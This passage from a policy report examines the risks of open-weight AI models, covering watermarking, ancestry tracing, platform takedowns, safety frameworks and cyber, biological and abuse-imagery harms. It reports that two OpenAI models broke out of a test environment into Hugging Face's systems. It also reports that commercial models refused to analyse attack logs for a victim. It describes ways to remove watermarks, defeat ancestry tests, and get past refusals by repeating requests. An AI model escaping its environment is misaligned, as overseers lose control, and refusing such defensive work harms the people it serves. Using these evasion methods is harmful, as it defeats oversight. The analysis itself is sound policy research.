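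Bakshi and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written news passages. The table shows the share of passages from a watermarked Llama-2-7B that it caught. The last column is for a 2024 watermark that is easier for an attacker to work out because it favours the same tokens in every context.

| Change to the model or text | OpenStamp | Fixed-list watermark |
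|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 4-bit quantization | 100% | 99.4% |
| Another model paraphrases the text | 90.7% | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions, then writing news | 100% | 96.5% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions, then following instructions | 69.9% | 70.7% |

A 1% false-alarm rate is high when few of the texts come from the model. If the model wrote 100 of 10,000 documents, the detector might catch 99 of them but would also wrongly flag 99 others. At a rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only about ten, and OpenStamp still caught nearly every passage at that setting in tests based on scientific papers. But Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that neither rate is guaranteed, because unmarked text from a different source can score differently.

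Longer fine-tuning on web text weakened all the watermarks tested. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that merging models is also very effective at removing watermarks, and that people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Many users could therefore remove a watermark without meaning to. OpenStamp may survive merging better than most, since *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that watermarks made by editing the weights directly survived it better than those added through training.

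Scharff and colleagues improved trained watermarks by simulating merges during training. Each training step averages the watermarked model with the unmarked original, then adjusts the weights so that the averaged model also produces the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the new training data, and to 28–40% on other subjects.

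OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the original last layer secret, because anyone who had both versions could subtract one from the other to find ΔW. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public, and outsiders have to ask the developer to check a text. An attacker could replace the last layer and train a new one, but this takes a lot of compute. After 800 million tokens of training, the test model was still far worse at predicting text than before the replacement.

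### Inferring a model's ancestry

Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in an open model may want to warn the people using models derived from it, but uploaders often don't say what their model came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

Comparing two models' weights can show that they are related even if the developer added no watermark. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the random numbers that every model starts from. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because moving a unit along with its connections doesn't change the model's answers. The random starting weights influence which unit ends up with which function. Fine-tuning mostly leaves the finished model's units in place, whereas a separately trained model has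 its own order.

The test pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other. In related models, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on. In unrelated models, the pairing is a random shuffle. A rank correlation measures how well the order matches:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units. A perfect match gives 1, and a random shuffle gives about 0. A perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 tries with five units, and about once in 3.6 million with ten. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from every layer.

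The test produces a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well. The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a threshold. At one in a million, the test wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, provided that training treats all positions alike, as standard methods do. Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly picked out the 69 related pairs. It even identified a descendant of Llama 2 that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2.

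Someone can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. A second version handles shuffling by pairing the units twice, using two different sets of each unit's incoming connections, and checking whether the pairings agree. Shuffling moves both sets together, so the pairings still agree for related models. The second version has no exact false-alarm rate, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like chance. It still recognised a model after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 main blocks of hidden units with a newly trained one.

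*modelDNA* traces copies that have been quantized or merged. It compares samples of the weights, so it doesn't need to download whole models. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. Because a merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents, the program can also estimate each parent's share. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. It made no false matches among 107 difficult unrelated pairs, but a test that small can't rule out a false-match rate of nearly 3%.

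Some other ancestry tests are less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked a common method that compares models' internal activity. Pairs of unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, but one published test treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. A company that relied on that threshold could wrongly accuse a competitor of copying.

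### What tracing can't reveal

A watermark identifies the model but not the person using it, because every public copy has the same one. A developer could put a different watermark in each copy it gives to vetted partners to find out who leaked one. However, partners who compared their copies might be able to remove the differences.

Ancestry tests usually need both sets of weights, but a company that sells access to an altered model through an API can keep that model's weights private. Investigators can compare the models' answers instead, but *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that heavy modification can hide a relationship and that independently developed models can give similar answers. Zhu and colleagues' test classifies a new model trained on another model's answers as unrelated, because the new model starts from its own random weights.

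The main limit of tracing is that it needs the model's output or weights to examine, and a person who uses a private copy to plan a crime may never publish either. The UK AI Security Institute compares provenance tools to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a careful offender can avoid leaving prints. The institute thinks the main barrier to using these tools is getting distribution platforms to adopt them.

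### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, Stokel-Walker reports. The company can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can appeal, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce misuse before sharing anything that could generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror content. The company can act case by case on material outside its listed categories, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy doesn't define the criteria for doing so.

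The word "designed" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The altered GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in October 2026 had "for offensive cyber" in its name. Another from the same uploader, without those words, remained available to anyone who accepted its conditions. Banning models for their stated purpose, and not just for missing refusals, would explain that difference. It would not explain why a third altered GLM-5.3 also stayed up, since its listing described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had treated the models differently.

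A rule based on stated purpose is also easy to evade, since an uploader can give the same file a neutral name.

### Testing thousands of uploads

Testing what each model can do would be fairer than judging it by its name, but it would take far more work. Automated malware scans already cover the whole site. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories found five "uncensored" models rigged to infect their users' computers. These scans look for harmful code in a model's files, so they can't show whether the model would help someone write an attack.

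To find out whether an altered model is dangerous, the hosting company has to run it. Japan's AI Safety Institute spent about $679 testing GLM-5.3 on 41 hacking tasks. At that price, testing the roughly 6,500 models labelled as altered in July would cost about $4.4 million. Most are probably smaller and cheaper to run, but new ones keep arriving, and hacking is only one of the dangers to test for. The company would also have to decide what result justifies removal, because a model that scores well on hacking tasks is also useful to defenders.

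Ancestry tests could reduce the work. If Hugging Face tested an altered model and decided to ban it, it could use an ancestry test to search for close copies under other names. *modelDNA* takes about two minutes to sample a medium-sized model, so 100 computers could cover 3 million models in about six weeks. The company would still need people to review the matches, since someone might have restored the refusals in a descendant of the banned model.

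### Nvidia's purchase of the platform

Nvidia, a much larger company, may soon make these decisions. On 3 September 2026 its chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). In November Stokel-Walker referred to it as a purchase, but it is unclear whether the sale has closed.

Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could easily pay for more testing, but it has a commercial reason to keep as many models available as possible, because many people run open models on its chips. It also has large customers and government relationships to protect, which could push it towards stricter rules.

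### Whether takedowns work

The argument for takedowns is that many people who couldn't alter a model themselves won't look far for an altered one. This fits Alan Woodward's worry about mass distribution. A takedown makes a model harder to find and breaks existing links to it. Large file sizes also help limit the spread of copies. At 1,508 gigabytes, a full copy of GLM-5.3 takes about 33 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, and few volunteers can afford to store and send files that large.

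The argument against relying on hosting platforms to remove models is that copies move elsewhere. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Users organised to download the models and upload them again to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Volunteers have also begun archiving altered language models that they expect sites to remove, according to a December 2026 post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR. However, their whole public collection was smaller than one full copy of GLM-5.3.

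The Civitai case is weaker evidence against takedowns than it first appears. Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period, which also gave other users time to save copies. Those copies went to Hugging Face, another large site with its own rules, which could have recognised the models as they arrived if the two sites had shared ancestry data. Faster, coordinated removals would probably work better, but they would give uploaders less chance to object to mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how many people stop looking for a model after it is taken down.

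The benefit of removing an altered copy also depends on what remains available. Hugging Face still hosts the official GLM-5.3, which already helps with many hacking tasks, so removal matters mainly for the plainly harmful requests that the official version usually refuses.

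## How far the mismatch makes open release riskier

Developers add most of their hosted safeguards when a model becomes dangerous, so releasing the weights removes the most protection from the most dangerous models. The extra harm depends on what attackers could already do, and it differs a lot between kinds of harm. The evidence is best for hacking, but that is also where defenders gain the most from open models.

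### Four premises and what follows from them

The argument that open release is riskier goes like this:

1. When a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, leading developers' safety plans rely largely on hosted safeguards.
2. A developer that publishes the weights loses control of those safeguards.
3. Other people can cheaply remove the safeguards that remain in the weights.
4. Open models reach the same abilities as closed ones within months.

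If all of this is true, careful practice at closed companies protects the public only until an open model becomes as capable as theirs. A developer that wants to publish weights then has to limit what the model can do, delay the release or accept the risk. Moonshot limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, but both still published models that are good at hacking, so they also accepted some risk.

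Releasing weights means losing control of the model almost by definition, and earlier sections gave evidence that removing its safeguards takes few resources. Attackers may not need to remove them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The claim about timing is well supported for hacking, where Barry puts the lag at 6–7 months, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

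*Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, gives an early example of the mismatch. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and released it with extra protections. By July 2025 an updated DeepSeek-R1, with open weights and few constraints, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. The index doesn't measure weapons knowledge, so the score doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but nobody outside DeepSeek could tell whether the company had checked.

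### What safety plans require at a threshold

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety plans rely partly on safeguards that open release would remove. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework's examples of safeguards against malicious users include refusals, usage monitoring and reserving risky functions for trusted customers. Of these, only refusals would survive a release. The protections Anthropic activated for Opus 4 included classifiers on the server and tighter security against theft of the weights. Publishing the weights would defeat that security, so a plan like this effectively rules out open release above its capability threshold.

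Meta, which did publish weights, took a different approach in its 2025 framework. If a model could significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. That is a sensible rule for an open-weight developer, but outsiders couldn't check whether Meta followed it. CFG points out that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, and had never promised to publish one.

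An open-weight developer could replace each hosted safeguard with a commitment that still has an effect after release. The right-hand column draws on methods from earlier sections.

| Hosted developer's commitment | Possible open-weight commitment |
|---|---|
| Run classifiers on requests and answers | Filter the dangerous subject out of the training data, and show how much fine-tuning it takes to restore it |
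| Monitor use and ban accounts | Host the model first, and require large hosts to keep logs |
| Reserve risky functions for trusted users | Publish a version without those functions and host the full one |
| Fix weaknesses after launch | Test the most dangerous version an attacker could make before launch |
| Protect the weights from theft | Name the level of ability above which the weights stay private |

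Safety commitments for open-weight models are harder to carry out. The developer of a hosted model can add a classifier in front of a finished model, but filtering the training data requires deciding what is dangerous before the main training run. These commitments may also make the model less useful to everyone, including people whom the developer of a hosted model would have trusted.

A developer could also tie the release date to the state of the world's defences. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a Substack essay on American policy, suggests this for hosted models. A company would first give a strong hacking model to selected defenders, then to all security teams as they fix important software, and finally to the public with light safeguards. For an open model, the last step would be publishing the weights. Z.ai waited a fixed two weeks, and nothing suggests it would have waited longer if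 its partners had still been fixing flaws.

### European and American rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act and covers both open and closed models. CFG explains that the code encourages developers who release weights to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream developers, because they can't easily monitor a model afterwards. The Act excuses many open models from some paperwork, but not those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk.

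The code also takes marginal risk into account by exempting a model from its security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it means that every strong open release reduces the security requirements for closed developers too.

The United States treats open models in nearly the opposite way. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government can test advanced models before release, and on 4 August officials showed the framework to large AI companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer has to restrict its own employees' access,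 store the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. However, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open models, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that an open model could face review after a jump in ability. The government had not published the framework's text by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. According to Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

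American officials therefore get 30 days with hosted models, which developers can still monitor, patch and withdraw after release, but no time with open-weight models, which developers can't. If the aim is to catch dangerous models before it is too late, the scheme should give priority to open-weight models. A voluntary American scheme probably couldn't have covered Z.ai or Moonshot, but it could have covered the open models of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

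### What attackers could do already

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known case for caution about such warnings in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that a study of misuse has to compare a released model with what people could do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

An estimate of marginal risk should also account for existing defences and how easily people could improve them. A model that writes phishing emails adds little risk if criminals already write good ones and email filters catch both kinds. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

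People have since made the same point about much stronger models. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open model from 2025 with the right software around it could have done the same in most networks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the flaws that models like Mythos find. Some of the most damaging criminals barely need software flaws. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how members of the hacking group Scattered Spider tricked companies' support staff into helping them bypass multi-factor authentication, the login check beyond a password.

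These are good reasons to doubt that an open model gives expert attackers much that is new, but it may still matter, because attacks that were already possible can become common when their price falls. Ament, Edelman and Barry measured one such price for Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). They describe the "patch gap", the time between a software company publishing a fix and users receiving it. An attacker can study the published fix to work out the flaw, which used to take considerable time and skill, or special access to a frontier model.

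The team had GLM-5.3 attack six versions of the Firefox browser, using only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six, for about $1,000 each. Each attack used a web page that would let the attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened it in that version of Firefox. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. However, the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation and early tests, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after it had spent about as much. An attacker starting from nothing would pay much more than $1,000 for the first exploit, though less for each later one.

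Marginal risk also depends on the model chosen for comparison. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because other models were already about as dangerous. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this baseline a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's argument works well when several equally capable open models already exist, but much less well for the first open model to reach a new level of capability, as GLM-5.3 did in hacking. Comparing such a model with an equally capable closed one leaves out the closed model's filters and logs.

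### The attacks that haven't appeared

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn 2026 that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos-level hacking ability more than a month before, yet there was "little public evidence" that much had changed. If open models with that ability were so dangerous, some harm should have been visible by then. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, because incidents would have increased faster but the level of risk would not have changed suddenly. He also pointed out that the people warning of the danger had made a falsifiable prediction.

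Lambert partly revised this view on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He discusses "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that led people to ask whether the predicted harm had begun. He largely stands by his argument but is "nervous" about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He expects people to manage, though not smoothly.

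Black October doesn't settle the matter for either side. Disclosed flaws have been reported and often fixed, so a wave of disclosures could mean that defenders are doing well. Lambert gives no evidence that anyone used open models to find these flaws. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but notes that the industry had a long history of large thefts before AI.

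The lack of publicly attributed attacks is weak evidence too, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran in private. Suppose criminals had used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks, and investigators had a 5% chance of tracing each one to the model. The chance that they would trace none is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

So a clean public record would be quite likely even if the attacks had happened. But a clean record does count against the most extreme predictions, because people would notice a collapse of public infrastructure even if nobody traced it to a model. Two months is also a short time, and criminals may be slower than researchers to adopt new tools. The evidence so far favours Lambert's "acceleration" over a disaster, but gives little indication of how large the acceleration is.

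### The cost of running a large model

Downloaded weights are useless without computers that can run them. 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises an earlier argument by Lambert that critics of open weights overlook the hardware and software needed to turn a large model into an effective attacker. The argument holds for a person with a laptop. As models grow, these requirements exclude more of the people who might act on impulse.

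It excludes organised criminals much less, because they can rent. At $3 an hour for each chip, running Kimi K3 on the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for 48 hours would cost:

64 × 48 × $3 = $9,216

According to Uren, the US Justice Department attributes more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments to Scattered Spider, or around $1 million per intrusion. A group with that income could easily afford the computers. Some of its leading members were teenagers.

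Most attackers wouldn't need to rent chips, since many companies sell access to open models by the token. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. If expensive hardware leads attackers to use these services, hosts could watch for misuse and stop it. But Ament and colleagues reached GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, and none of them blocked the work. The team had described it as a security exercise, which an attacker could do too.

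### Defenders use the same models

The break-in at Hugging Face also produced the best example of an open model helping a defender. The company first tried using commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding models. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the commercial models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim investigating an attack from a criminal planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no passwords or other sensitive data left the company.

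Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of DeepLearning.AI, goes further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) and argues that open models increase safety by making cyber defence easier.

More generally, Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders should benefit more than attackers from wide access. Defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. They also have more to gain, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. Saxe adds that AI has been able to help with impersonation fraud for years but has not transformed crime.

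The Hugging Face case supports a narrower conclusion than Ng draws. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so the company needed a model that would read attack data and run privately, not one that could build new exploits. An open model with limited hacking ability might have done just as well. A closed developer could also have solved the refusal problem by vetting Hugging Face in advance, but Hugging Face would then have had to send its data to someone else's servers.

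The patch gap is harder for defenders to overcome, however quickly AI helps them find flaws. The time during which users are exposed is roughly:

exposure = time until users have the fix − time needed to build the exploit

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and the exploit takes two days to build, users are exposed for about five days. Delivering the fix in three and a half days would cut that to a day and a half. Software companies can therefore greatly reduce the risk without controlling AI models, for instance by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This is easier for a browser than for a hospital's old equipment, which may never get an update.

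In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe too warns that criminals can use open models to find unknown security flaws without being observed and to run long romance and investment scams with little human effort. But he concludes that policymakers should stop concentrating on denying attackers access. That may be right for models already released, since nobody can withdraw them. It doesn't mean the next developer should release a stronger one, because a delay gives defenders more time to do the work he recommends.

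### Control over AI and the money behind the warnings

Keeping the strongest models closed lets a few companies decide who may use them and on what terms. Lambert (2026) opens *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, by asking who should control a technology that could become the most powerful tool humanity has built. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), Stan reports, for example, that the big companies have read the rules of the secret American framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. It is also unclear which "trusted partners" will get early access to the models, or whether any foreign government will. A country without its own leading AI company has good reason to prefer a model that no one else can switch off.

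Open weights spread this power only partly. Many people can run and adapt a released model, but training the next one still takes enormous resources, so a few companies decide what is available to download. The objection is also about whether the public gets strong models at all, and a year's delay would still leave people with them. But the delay would matter a great deal if a small group used a large lead to gain lasting political control, and tests of hacking ability don't measure how likely that is. Someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse could reasonably accept all four premises and still favour release.

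The companies that warn about open models often compete with them. Uren cites an Axios report in which a source close to the Trump administration said leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Ng accuses companies of stoking fear to win regulation that favours them. The lobbying claim rests on one anonymous source, but the companies have an obvious motive, since a free model of similar quality takes customers away from them.

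Some companies also have a commercial interest in open release. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models and sells the chips that run them. Its chief executive met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before officials presented a framework that exempts open models, according to Mitchell. There is no public evidence that the meetings influenced the exemption. A Z.ai director told ChinaTalk in 2025 that openness was necessary to get people to use the company's models. These interests matter less where testers with less at stake agree, as the American and Japanese government institutes did about GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Closed developers' recommendations based on such results deserve more suspicion. Fasano and colleagues themselves say that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

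### Hacking, biology and sexual abuse imagery

For **hacking**, open models are close behind hosted ones, and their abilities are well measured. Time is unusually valuable here because defenders can use the same tools and fix the flaws, so a delay of a few months can permanently remove some targets. The long-run effect could still favour attackers or defenders. Ament and colleagues decline to predict the overall balance, which seems right given the evidence.

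**Biological weapons** could do far more damage, but there is less evidence about what models add. CFG compares two 2025 reports. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised biological design tools and found that these tools couldn't create a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND, a research organisation, warned that language models were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both agreed that making a biological threat still took considerable scientific expertise. Models have improved a lot since then, so that conclusion is less reassuring now.

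The case for caution is stronger for detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens than for hacking skill, even though the evidence of present danger is thinner. A new vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a browser update. Far fewer people need this knowledge than need to test their own software, so withholding it does less harm than withholding hacking skill. Data filtering also works better for pathogen knowledge than for hacking skill. Checks by companies that make DNA add a defence that doesn't depend on the model.

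**Sexual abuse imagery** falls outside the argument about frontier models. Offenders already use older open image models that run on ordinary computers, so how far open models trail closed ones makes little difference. Kapoor and colleagues, who were sceptical about much of the evidence on misuse, concluded in 2024 that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk of sexual images made without people's consent. Victims also gain nothing from having the same tool. Withholding a model like GLM-5.3 would do nothing about this harm, because even the altered version that the startup Abliteration sells can't produce images or video. Filtering the training images of new image models, detecting uploads and prosecuting offenders are more relevant.

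### CFG's tiered-release proposal

Between publishing everything and publishing nothing, CFG proposes that the evidence of safety should determine how openly a developer may release a model. The arrangement has roughly four levels:

| What testing finds | Who gets access |
|---|---|
| Low risk, as for most models today | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a danger threshold, but clearly useful to science | Credentialed researchers can download the weights |
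| Too risky to hand over, but safe to study under supervision | Researchers experiment in a "sandbox" without holding the weights |
| No safe way to release | Nobody outside the developer gets the weights |

CFG's main change would be to have government institutes such as AISI, rather than each developer, set the standard by defining danger thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields like chemical weapons. A developer would make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a model meets the standard. Worst-case testing, which OpenAI did for gpt-oss as a voluntary exception, would become something like a normal requirement. Most existing models could stay available.

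CFG also wants governments to prepare for misuse that isn't prevented. National agencies would record AI-related incidents in the same way, practise responding to attacks that use open models, and tighten controls on laboratory equipment and materials. Better incident records would help answer Lambert's question of whether attacks are increasing, though they wouldn't show which model an attacker had run in private.

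The proposal is more convincing as a procedure than as a set of rules, because it leaves the thresholds to be worked out. The disagreement between RAND and the National Academies suggests how hard it will be to set them in biology. For hacking, GLM-5.3 would be an obvious candidate for restricted access, but a programme limited to credentialed researchers could shut out the small companies that most need help with defence. CFG accepts that some models may eventually become too capable to be safe at any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. This is the concentration of power its critics fear, although CFG would prefer governments and scientists to agree on such restrictions internationally.

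Getting developers to take part is a bigger problem than the scheme's design. A single developer outside the scheme can publish the kind of model that its members have agreed to restrict, and the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Uren suspects that Beijing won't tolerate ever more powerful models with removable safeguards for long, and in July there were reports that it was considering export controls. But AsiaOne reported that the draft controls China published in October exempted technology already public through open-source releases and offered simpler licensing for open-source exports.
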